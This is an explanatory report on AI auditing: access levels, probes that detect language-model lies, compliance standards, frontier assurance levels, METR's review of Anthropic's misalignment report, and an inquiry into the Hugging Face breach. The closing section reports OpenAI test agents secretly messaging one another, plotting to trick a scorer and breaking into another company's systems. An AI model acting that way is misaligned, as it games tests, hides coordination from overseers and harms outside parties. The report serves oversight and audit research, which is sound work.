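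Auditors who write their own test inputs have a great advantage because they can create large samples. Gao and colleagues used 48,048 matched pairs, and the 1.92-point gap they found for GPT-3.5 was about 18 times its standard error. But a larger sample reduces only random error, so it does not help if the sample represents the wrong population or if many applicants withhold their sex or race.

### What queries cannot show

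Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, however many queries the auditor sends. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. An auditor who sends 10,000 typical queries and sees no failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that answers a billion queries would fail 300,000 times. Failures that occur only on an unusual input, such as a hidden trigger phrase, are the hardest to find this way.

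With black-box access, an auditor also cannot tell which part of a system produced an answer. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model was trained to refuse or because a filter blocked the request, and the auditor cannot test the model and the filter separately. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, since language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

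White-box access lets an auditor use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, rather than relying on trial and error. Fine-tuning can test for dormant abilities, because a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. White-box access can also provide better evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. Thousands of untailored answers would be weak evidence against this. It would be stronger evidence if a program reading the model's activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, because the model would then seem to lack the information it needs to tailor its answers. This assumes the program could detect that information if it were there.

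Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data and internal test results, helps auditors trace problems to the developer's decisions. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Auditors who can see the developer's internal test results can concentrate on what the developer did not examine.

This argument is strong for rare failures, hidden abilities and causes, but weaker for average disparities, which auditors can measure from outputs alone. Outsiders can also use some white-box methods by developing attacks on an openly available model and then trying them on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice,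 and that black-box access carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that queries are useful, but they want every audit to disclose the auditor's access so that readers do not mistake a limited test for a thorough one.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets, such as a model's weights or training methods, as well as personal information in training data or user records. Stolen weights could also help people misuse a dangerous model. When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

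The dispute now extends to what auditors may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon took a similar position. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. Reuters' anonymous sources said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises might take proprietary information to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source said that the information an auditor needs to judge a model's risk can be information the company considers secret, which leads to arguments and redactions.

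Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors analyze it remotely, perhaps after they develop their methods on a mock model and mock data. It can admit auditors to a secure room, much as nuclear sites admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It can also bind them by confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the level that employees already pose. They add that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

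The technical safeguards are incomplete. Sharing a few of a model's weights is probably harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct much more of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want companies to have a way to challenge specific requests. They acknowledge that companies may be less able to enforce confidentiality on auditors than on their own staff. Privacy is harder to protect than secrecy, because a secure room prevents an auditor from copying people's records but not from reading them.

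Companies also have a motive to refuse access because an audit might reveal poor performance or careless management and expose them to lawsuits, and safeguards against leaks don't remove that motive. For this reason, Casper and colleagues expect companies to keep limiting access unless the law requires more. *Addressing the regulatory gap* endorses their case against black-box access and notes that outside researchers often get only what companies choose to grant, which is sometimes just documentation.

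### An experiment with simulated auditors

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much each form of access helps, which neither side of this debate had done. The study simulated auditors with different resources. Each simulated auditor is a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. The researchers varied how much of the audited system the probe could access, how many queries it had, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained, which represented computing power. They trained a probe 64 times for each combination to separate real effects from luck.

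| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Probe's task | Estimate the demographic parity gap | Tell altered answers from honest ones | Tell lies from honest replies |
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 1 to 1,400 per classifier | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
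| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

With the least access, the probe received only the system's answer. The next level added the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the activations of hidden layers (the intermediate stages of a neural network's calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

For fairness gaps, access mattered less than probe size or the number of queries. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was large enough to use them. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This is expected because the gap depends only on the system's outputs.

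The benefit of computing power is less relevant to real audits. An auditor who can send enough queries can count the answers for each group, which takes almost no computing. The probes needed more computing because they had to learn from 1,155 other classifiers how to estimate a gap from at most 100 queries. Some of the smallest probes also had layers only one or two units wide, so they were bound to do badly.

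The researchers scored the other two tasks by AUROC, the same "area under the curve" used in the child-welfare audit. For lies, AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

In the second task, a dishonest company sometimes reports the system's answer to a different input. Probes given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or parameters, because either answer could be genuine. Access to the system's numerical score raised the probes' average result across all query and parameter budgets by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, perhaps because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose.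 More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes seldom helped.

### Detecting lies in language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used replies from a public collection in which users ask language models whether simple statements are true. The model had instructions to answer truthfully in some conversations and to deceive in others. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

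| What the probe could see | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer provided most of the benefit of access. A probe with access to that layer and 100 replies did slightly better than one with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best neural networks.

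The benefit of full access differed between models, which the averages don't show. With 3,000 replies and a small probe given only text, AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral's model was also the only one for which more replies could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers.

The researchers then tested the same probes on other kinds of lies, in which a model denied knowing an answer after the user had stated a harmful purpose, deliberately chose a wrong option, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For deliberately wrong choices, AUROC was 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than guessing.

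Suppose a probe's suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold so that the probe wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 95 per cent of lies, and one with 0.67 about 15 per cent. Even the better probe would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. Among 10,000 replies with 100 lies, it would flag about 95 lies and 495 honest replies.

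Training on more examples of the familiar lies did not reliably help the probes detect unfamiliar ones. For probes using all the hidden layers, average performance on unfamiliar lies rose slightly up to 300 training replies, then fell from 0.70 to 0.67 at 3,000. It did improve for some models and kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned features specific to the training lies, possibly including traces of the instruction to deceive. If so, the score of 0.99 partly measures how well a probe detects that instruction, while an auditor would be more concerned about lies the model was not told to tell.

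### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. If a company will not reveal a model's internals, an auditor measuring a fairness gap could ask for more queries instead and lose little. More queries would not help an auditor detect altered answers from yes-or-no outputs. For detecting familiar lies, a company might reveal only one hidden layer, which would protect more of its secrets than full white-box access. For unfamiliar lies, neither more layers nor more replies of the same kind reliably helped. Training on a wider variety of lies might help more, but the experiment did not test this.

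The exact trade-offs between access and data will not carry over to other audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from synthetic data. All three tasks used the same family of probes, and another method might achieve more with the same access and data. The experiment also left out most of what Casper and colleagues ask for, including fine-tuning the model, using its gradients to search for failures, and reading its training data and documentation. It showed that access to one hidden layer was enough for one kind of detector to recognise one kind of lie, but not that it is enough for an audit of a language model.

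Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each objective, instead of access alone. The differences between Mistral's model and Gemma suggest that a rule based on one model could require too much or too little for another. Researchers need full access to a system to measure the trade-offs between access, data and computing power, so this experiment used classifiers the team had trained and language models with public weights. Companies with closed models would have to give researchers full access at least once to establish how much access later auditors could do without.

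## Audits of documents and procedures against a standard

An auditor who cannot see inside a model can still examine the practices of the company that built it. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks an organisation's documents, records and statements from staff against a written list of requirements.

### How a compliance audit works

The standard's requirements are the audit's criteria. Suppose one requirement is that a company review every change to a model before releasing it. The auditor asks for the written procedure, a list of the year's changes and the record of each review. The auditor then interviews engineers and managers about how the reviews work in practice, and may learn that people often sign the review record after the release.

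Checking every record usually takes too long, so the auditor draws a random sample. Suppose the company made 400 changes and 20 of them had no review. A sample of 60 would miss all 20 about 4 per cent of the time, while a sample of 25 would miss them about 27 per cent of the time. If all 60 sampled records show a review, the auditor can be fairly confident that the company skipped fewer than 20 reviews.

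The auditor records each departure from the criteria as a finding and judges how serious it is. For example, one missing form is less serious than a failure to hold any reviews. After the company responds, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company met the requirement. A complete set of forms shows only that somebody recorded a review. To judge whether the reviews were any good, the auditor needs a criterion that defines a good review and enough expertise to apply it.

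### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is the auditor's formal statement, at a stated level of confidence, that the organisation met the criteria. The two usual levels come from accountancy. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the company complied in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest that the company had failed to comply. In the example above, an auditor giving limited assurance might check 25 records instead of 60, or rely mainly on interviews. (The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI companies are a separate scale.)

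*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* explains that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because financial auditors can follow every rule and still miss a serious problem. They work from samples and estimates, and a client may hide fraud well. The paper also criticises the terms "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance" as nearly meaningless to outsiders. It quotes an Australian standard under which limited assurance should raise a reader's confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability, so reasonable assurance is not equivalent to the 95 per cent confidence of a statistical test.

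### What the main standards require

Three recent standards supply criteria for AI audits. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish two, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes the third.

| Standard | Whom it addresses | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that develop or use AI | A management system with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and correction of failures | How well any model must perform, and how much risk is acceptable |
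| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors who are competent in AI, and enough time for each audit | Which tests, if any, the certifier should run on a model |
| IEEE 7003 (2024) | Developers and users of algorithmic systems | A "bias profile" that records decisions about bias, the people affected, the data and the risks throughout the system's life | Which measure of fairness to use, and how large a gap to allow |

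ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations a list of possible controls, such as procedures for checking data quality. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. The organisation also decides which of its activities its AI management system covers, so a buyer should check that a certificate applies to the product on offer.

A certificate of this kind concerns the management process. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between "process audits", which examine governance and quality management, and "technology-oriented audits", which examine what a system can do and how it behaves. A company that finds its hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 for women may satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 if it records the result, assesses the risk, has the responsible manager accept it and schedules another review, even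 if the tool continues to favour men. A small firm with a fair tool would fail if it had no written procedures.

Even so, the certificate gives a buyer information that a test does not, because a test covers only one version of a model, while a working management system should also catch problems in later versions.

### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

Before selling a high-risk AI system or putting it into use, a provider must show that it meets the requirements of the European Union's AI Act on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems the provider carries it out without a third party.

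The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the EU AI Act's rules on whether a system needs an outside assessment, which depends mainly on what the system is for. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need one under the Act's own procedure. A "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, carries it out. AI that forms part of a product already subject to EU safety law, such as a medical device, follows the procedure in that law.

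| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the requirements begin |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit, policing and other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems that fully apply official EU standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
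| AI in products subject to listed safety laws | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The requirements for the stand-alone systems were due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The delay also affects who must do the assessment. A provider of a biometric system can choose self-assessment only if it has applied official standards or specifications, so if neither exists when the rules begin, every such provider will need a notified body.

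Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes a self-assessment in which the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines both and continues to monitor the management system afterwards. It can also go beyond paperwork by demanding further tests, running its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and inspecting the trained model if it has exhausted other ways of verifying conformity.

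This procedure doesn't cover systems used in employment and education, which Article 43 of the AI Act leaves providers to assess themselves. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) nevertheless describes notified bodies as responsible for evaluating them. A European employer could buy a hiring tool that has a valid declaration of conformity but that no outsider has examined. The provider must still decide whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, whereas New York's law requires an outside auditor but no such verdict. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

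A product's manufacturer can avoid an outside assessment only if the product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. To increase the supply of assessors, the European Union lets some notified bodies under existing product laws also assess AI systems if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

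A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned the change in advance and documented it in the original assessment. Systems already on the market when the rules begin don't need an assessment until their design changes significantly. For example, a provider that sells the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that design without an assessment.

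### Yearly audits of very large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large platforms and search engines by outside auditors. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance about the company's compliance, including with its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The auditor formally has broad access. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* lists information about decision-making structures and data sources, explanations of algorithms, testing environments, staff and premises. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

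The paper's main criticism is that the platform proposes the benchmarks that the auditor will use. An auditor who thinks a benchmark could be better can say so in a "positive with comments" conclusion, which is still a pass. Suppose a platform must limit the risk that its recommendations harm teenagers, and its benchmark is that a committee reviews the risk every quarter. The platform could meet that benchmark without making its recommendations any safer.

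Independence is another weak point. The law bars fees that depend on the result and restricts auditors from selling the platform other services related to the matters they audit. But the detailed rules let a firm that audits a platform's accounts also audit its compliance with the Act. The paper raises the possibility that PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report on such a client. Auditors may also subcontract technical work, and a small specialist firm that hopes for more contracts has a reason to soften its criticism.

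The paper's main concern is a clause that lets auditors leave out elements they could not audit, as long as they explain why. An auditor could leave out whether a platform damages public debate, which is much harder to assess than whether it has a complaints form, and still produce a report that looks complete.

Google and Booking.com thought the required level of assurance was too demanding. Google argued that without established rules, auditors would apply it inconsistently. Booking.com said that other industries usually reserve reasonable assurance for highly quantitative matters. Their objection supports part of the critics' case, because if nobody has agreed how to measure a systemic risk, a statement of reasonable assurance about it conveys more certainty than the evidence can justify.

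The paper appeared in June 2024, before the first audit reports, and based its predictions on the law, companies' submissions and the history of accountancy. One prediction was that the four largest accounting firms would be among the main beneficiaries. The first published reports partly support this. EY audited Meta's and Google's services, but X hired FTI Consulting, a business consultancy, and the Wikimedia Foundation hired Holistic AI, a start-up, to audit Wikipedia.

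The rules also contain some protections. The audit report must include the contract between the platform and the auditor and identify the responsible staff, so outsiders can check whether the team included anyone qualified to study algorithms. The paper recommends that regulators also make auditors list any documents they requested and did not receive. This would take little effort and would show whether auditors get in practice the broad access they have on paper.

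Under the European Union's law amending the AI Act, these audits are now also among the first sources for assessing an AI system built into a very large platform, although the EU's AI Office can still investigate the system itself.

### DNA software that met its standard

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examines how much an audit can omit and still comply with its standard, using audits of probabilistic genotyping software. US crime laboratories use this software to interpret DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as it would be if an unknown person had instead. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases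 worldwide.

Before using such software in casework, a laboratory must validate it on samples with known contributors. Jin and colleagues treat this validation as an audit. It is not strictly a third-party audit, because the laboratory is the developer's customer and its own analysts supply some of the inputs. Jin and colleagues studied ASB 018, a 2020 standard from a standards body that the American Academy of Forensic Sciences set up.

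The researchers analysed five audit reports on STRmix from four laboratories, totalling more than 280 pages. They broke the standard into individual requirements and searched each report for a passage that could satisfy each one, choosing the most lenient reading whenever the wording was unclear. By this method, all five audits could pass. The researchers then compared the reports with the standard's aims, which they inferred from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found gaps at every stage.

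| Stage | Aim of the standard | What happened in the audits | Wording that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst's choices | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst has to estimate | Audits must evaluate user inputs, but the standard does not say how |
| Expectations | Define acceptable performance in advance | Reports used words such as "high" and "close" | Audits must "address" accuracy |
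| Measurement | Test a variety of samples | All five measured accuracy only on samples from one person | Studies must be "sufficient" |
| Judgement | Set limits on the software's use | No report used failures to rule out a type of sample | The standard does not define "limitations" |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Reports left out details of the samples and results | Supporting outside review is "incumbent upon" laboratories, but no "shall" makes it a requirement |

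If an audit supplies the true number of contributors to a DNA sample, its scope excludes a source of error that remains in casework. Analysts in New York City's laboratory underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of those samples produced false negatives. The New York report also said that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but the laboratory did not test this.

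Sample sizes varied without explanation. Maryland's state police laboratory tested 17 five-person mixtures, while New York tested 40. Even if the software had made no errors on Maryland's 17, the true share of such mixtures that cause an error could be as high as 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but no result could have counted as a failure because the laboratory had not stated beforehand what error rate it would accept.

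One of New York's reports called false positives "not a failure of STRmix". Some laboratories did decide to call any ratio in a certain range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, inconclusive. This protects a suspect from a weak false match, but a false ratio of 50,000 could still go before a jury.

The missing limits matter in court because a defence lawyer can argue that a sample falls outside the laboratory's validated range only if the audit establishes that range. Judges in *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston* excluded results from this kind of software on that ground, and the court in *United States v. Lewis* admitted some results and excluded others after considering similar questions. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated a program's compliance with standards, including those of the body behind ASB 018, as a reason to admit the evidence. A vague standard can therefore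 make evidence look more reliable to a judge without making it easier to challenge.

Jin and colleagues show what the standard's wording allows, but a strict inspector might still have failed some of these reports. The study suggests that laboratories could meet the new standard without changing what they already did. It does not show them exploiting loopholes, because three of the audits predate the standard and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance. The reports were the only five in a voluntary public repository, although the researchers expect about 100 to exist. Two of the five researchers also frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. However, the standard is public, so anyone can confirm that it requires "sufficient" studies without specifying a number.

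### A prototype that examines both process and results

Kim and colleagues designed a procedure that combines both kinds of evidence. They use "assurance" in their own sense, to mean a constructive examination of process and results throughout a system's life, and reserve "audit" for a later check of results alone.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities. A responsibility matrix shows whom to ask about each stage, from the original case for using AI to monitoring after release. After the interviews, the assessor collects data, code, models and documents. A "maturity matrix" describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for many aspects of the work.

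The matrix has separate grades for process and outcome. On whether a system suits the organisation, for example, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the task now and got approval for any changes. The outcome grade depends on whether the system fits their work. A check of procedures alone would miss cases where a team scores well on process but badly on outcome.

The report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The other three range from failing basic expectations to meeting the best current practice. A separate grade for inadequate access is useful because it prevents a company that withholds evidence from receiving a favourable opinion on the little it disclosed.

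The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They also gave six experts in auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views.

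The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would probably have missed. The document tool existed partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI. Its developers had not consulted the intended users properly and ended up, as one employee put it, "building something that no one was asking for". An assessment before development might have saved the cost of building it. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

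The trials were a weak test of the full procedure. The researchers did not collect data, performance results or documentation in either case, so they tried the interviews but not the examination of outcomes that distinguishes their design. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They used the first case to develop the matrix, so only the second could serve as a fresh trial. Members of the team did both assessments. The experts mostly approved of the design, but they had seen only a presentation of it. A research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services, partly funded the work.

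Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a proper test would follow organisations for years and compare those that use the procedure with those that do not. Volunteers may be hard to find. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

### Whether procedural audits reward paperwork

A single procedural audit can cover every system a company runs, including those still in development, and a later auditor can repeat it to check whether the company has fixed earlier failures. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) argues that audits should examine an organisation's processes and policies as well as the technology, and the abandoned document tool is a good example of why. Demanding records is also useful in itself. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, and Keyes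 and Austin had to reconstruct a dataset's history because the university had kept no notes on the project.

One objection to procedural audits is that organisations will produce whatever auditors check. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A company that knows an auditor will ask for risk assessments has a reason to write them, even if nobody uses them to make decisions. The case for procedural audits also assumes that good procedures lead to good systems. If they do not, a certificate mostly measures administrative skill. Kim and colleagues adopt the assumption as widely accepted but do not test it.

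The DNA audits also weaken the claim that procedural audits are repeatable. Two auditors will probably agree on whether a form exists, but they may well disagree on whether a study was "sufficient". Vague wording lets one standard suit laboratories with different equipment and cases, but it also leaves an auditor little basis for failing any of them.

Jin and colleagues propose a compromise in which a standard could let laboratories choose their own error rates but should require each one to state in advance the rate it will accept and the samples it intends to analyse. The standard should also specify who must do each task and the minimum required. They want people other than the standard's users, such as defence lawyers, to help write it, because laboratories will prefer flexibility.

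The same approach would improve an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 or Article 37. The auditor could require a company to write down, before testing, the largest gap between men and women it would tolerate and what it would do if the tool exceeded it. The audit would still cover procedure, but the company could fail it because of how its system behaves. A company might choose a lenient limit, but if it had to publish that limit, critics could at least challenge a specific number.

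## Audits inside frontier AI companies

Some developers of the most capable AI models already set limits in advance. Anthropic, for example, has thresholds for abilities such as automating AI research, and it publishes reports on how much risk its models pose. Such a report may cover what a model could do if misused or acting on its own, how well the company protects it from theft, or whether employees follow the company's safety rules. Unlike an auditor of a hiring tool, someone checking these claims cannot count past outcomes, because the catastrophes in question have not happened, and most of the evidence is confidential.

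### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outside auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information. These auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers models no more than a year behind the best available. It lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

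The proposed audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot could miss a more capable model that employees already use internally. Because few audits will cover everything, the proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
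|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through black-box queries, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records, some training data; staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
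| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; compromised hardware or monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

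At level 1, the auditor largely relies on the company's statements about anything the auditor cannot test. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it is examining is the one customers use. Only the top two levels are designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. Level 4 draws on arms control, and governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

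Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top levels several million a year. In January they considered level 1 feasible and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon.

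The proposal's independence rules are stricter at higher levels. Lead auditors should never hold shares in the company they audit, and from level 3 someone other than the company must pay them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditors may. Several of the proposal's many co-authors have an interest in it because they work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research.

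### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", meaning the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It added that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment existed.

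Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight", relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review does not fit neatly into the four levels, because a level 1 auditor would have tested the models but would not necessarily have seen the company's full internal argument.

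The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its training to make models behave well. The conclusion therefore weakens with each more capable model, and it was already three months old when METR published the review on 20 October.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also lacked confidence that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They agreed with the rating but did not accept much of the argument for it, so their agreement is weaker support for Anthropic than it first appears.

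Some examples that appear in the internal report but not the public one led the reviewers to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review corrects the overly favourable impression that the public report gives on its own, but the public still cannot inspect the examples and judge how serious they are.

Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Even an unused veto can mislead the public, because outsiders don't know whether the company has blocked other reviews. METR's reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It then issued an updated review, anticipating changes to the public report.

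### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their findings on 26 August.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which the agents had to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of text as proof. Some tasks were impossible because of errors in the test. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They sent over 70,000 messages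 and files, many about how to trick the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
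5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI added the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

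METR has separately described the access needed for a thorough investigation of this kind, according to The Decoder. The three investigators received only part of that access.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5 per cent of the agents, but not the internal model behind the other 95 per cent |
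| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 per cent of agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from changing the instructions or the test to see whether the model still attacked. They could reconstruct what the agents did much better than they could explain why.

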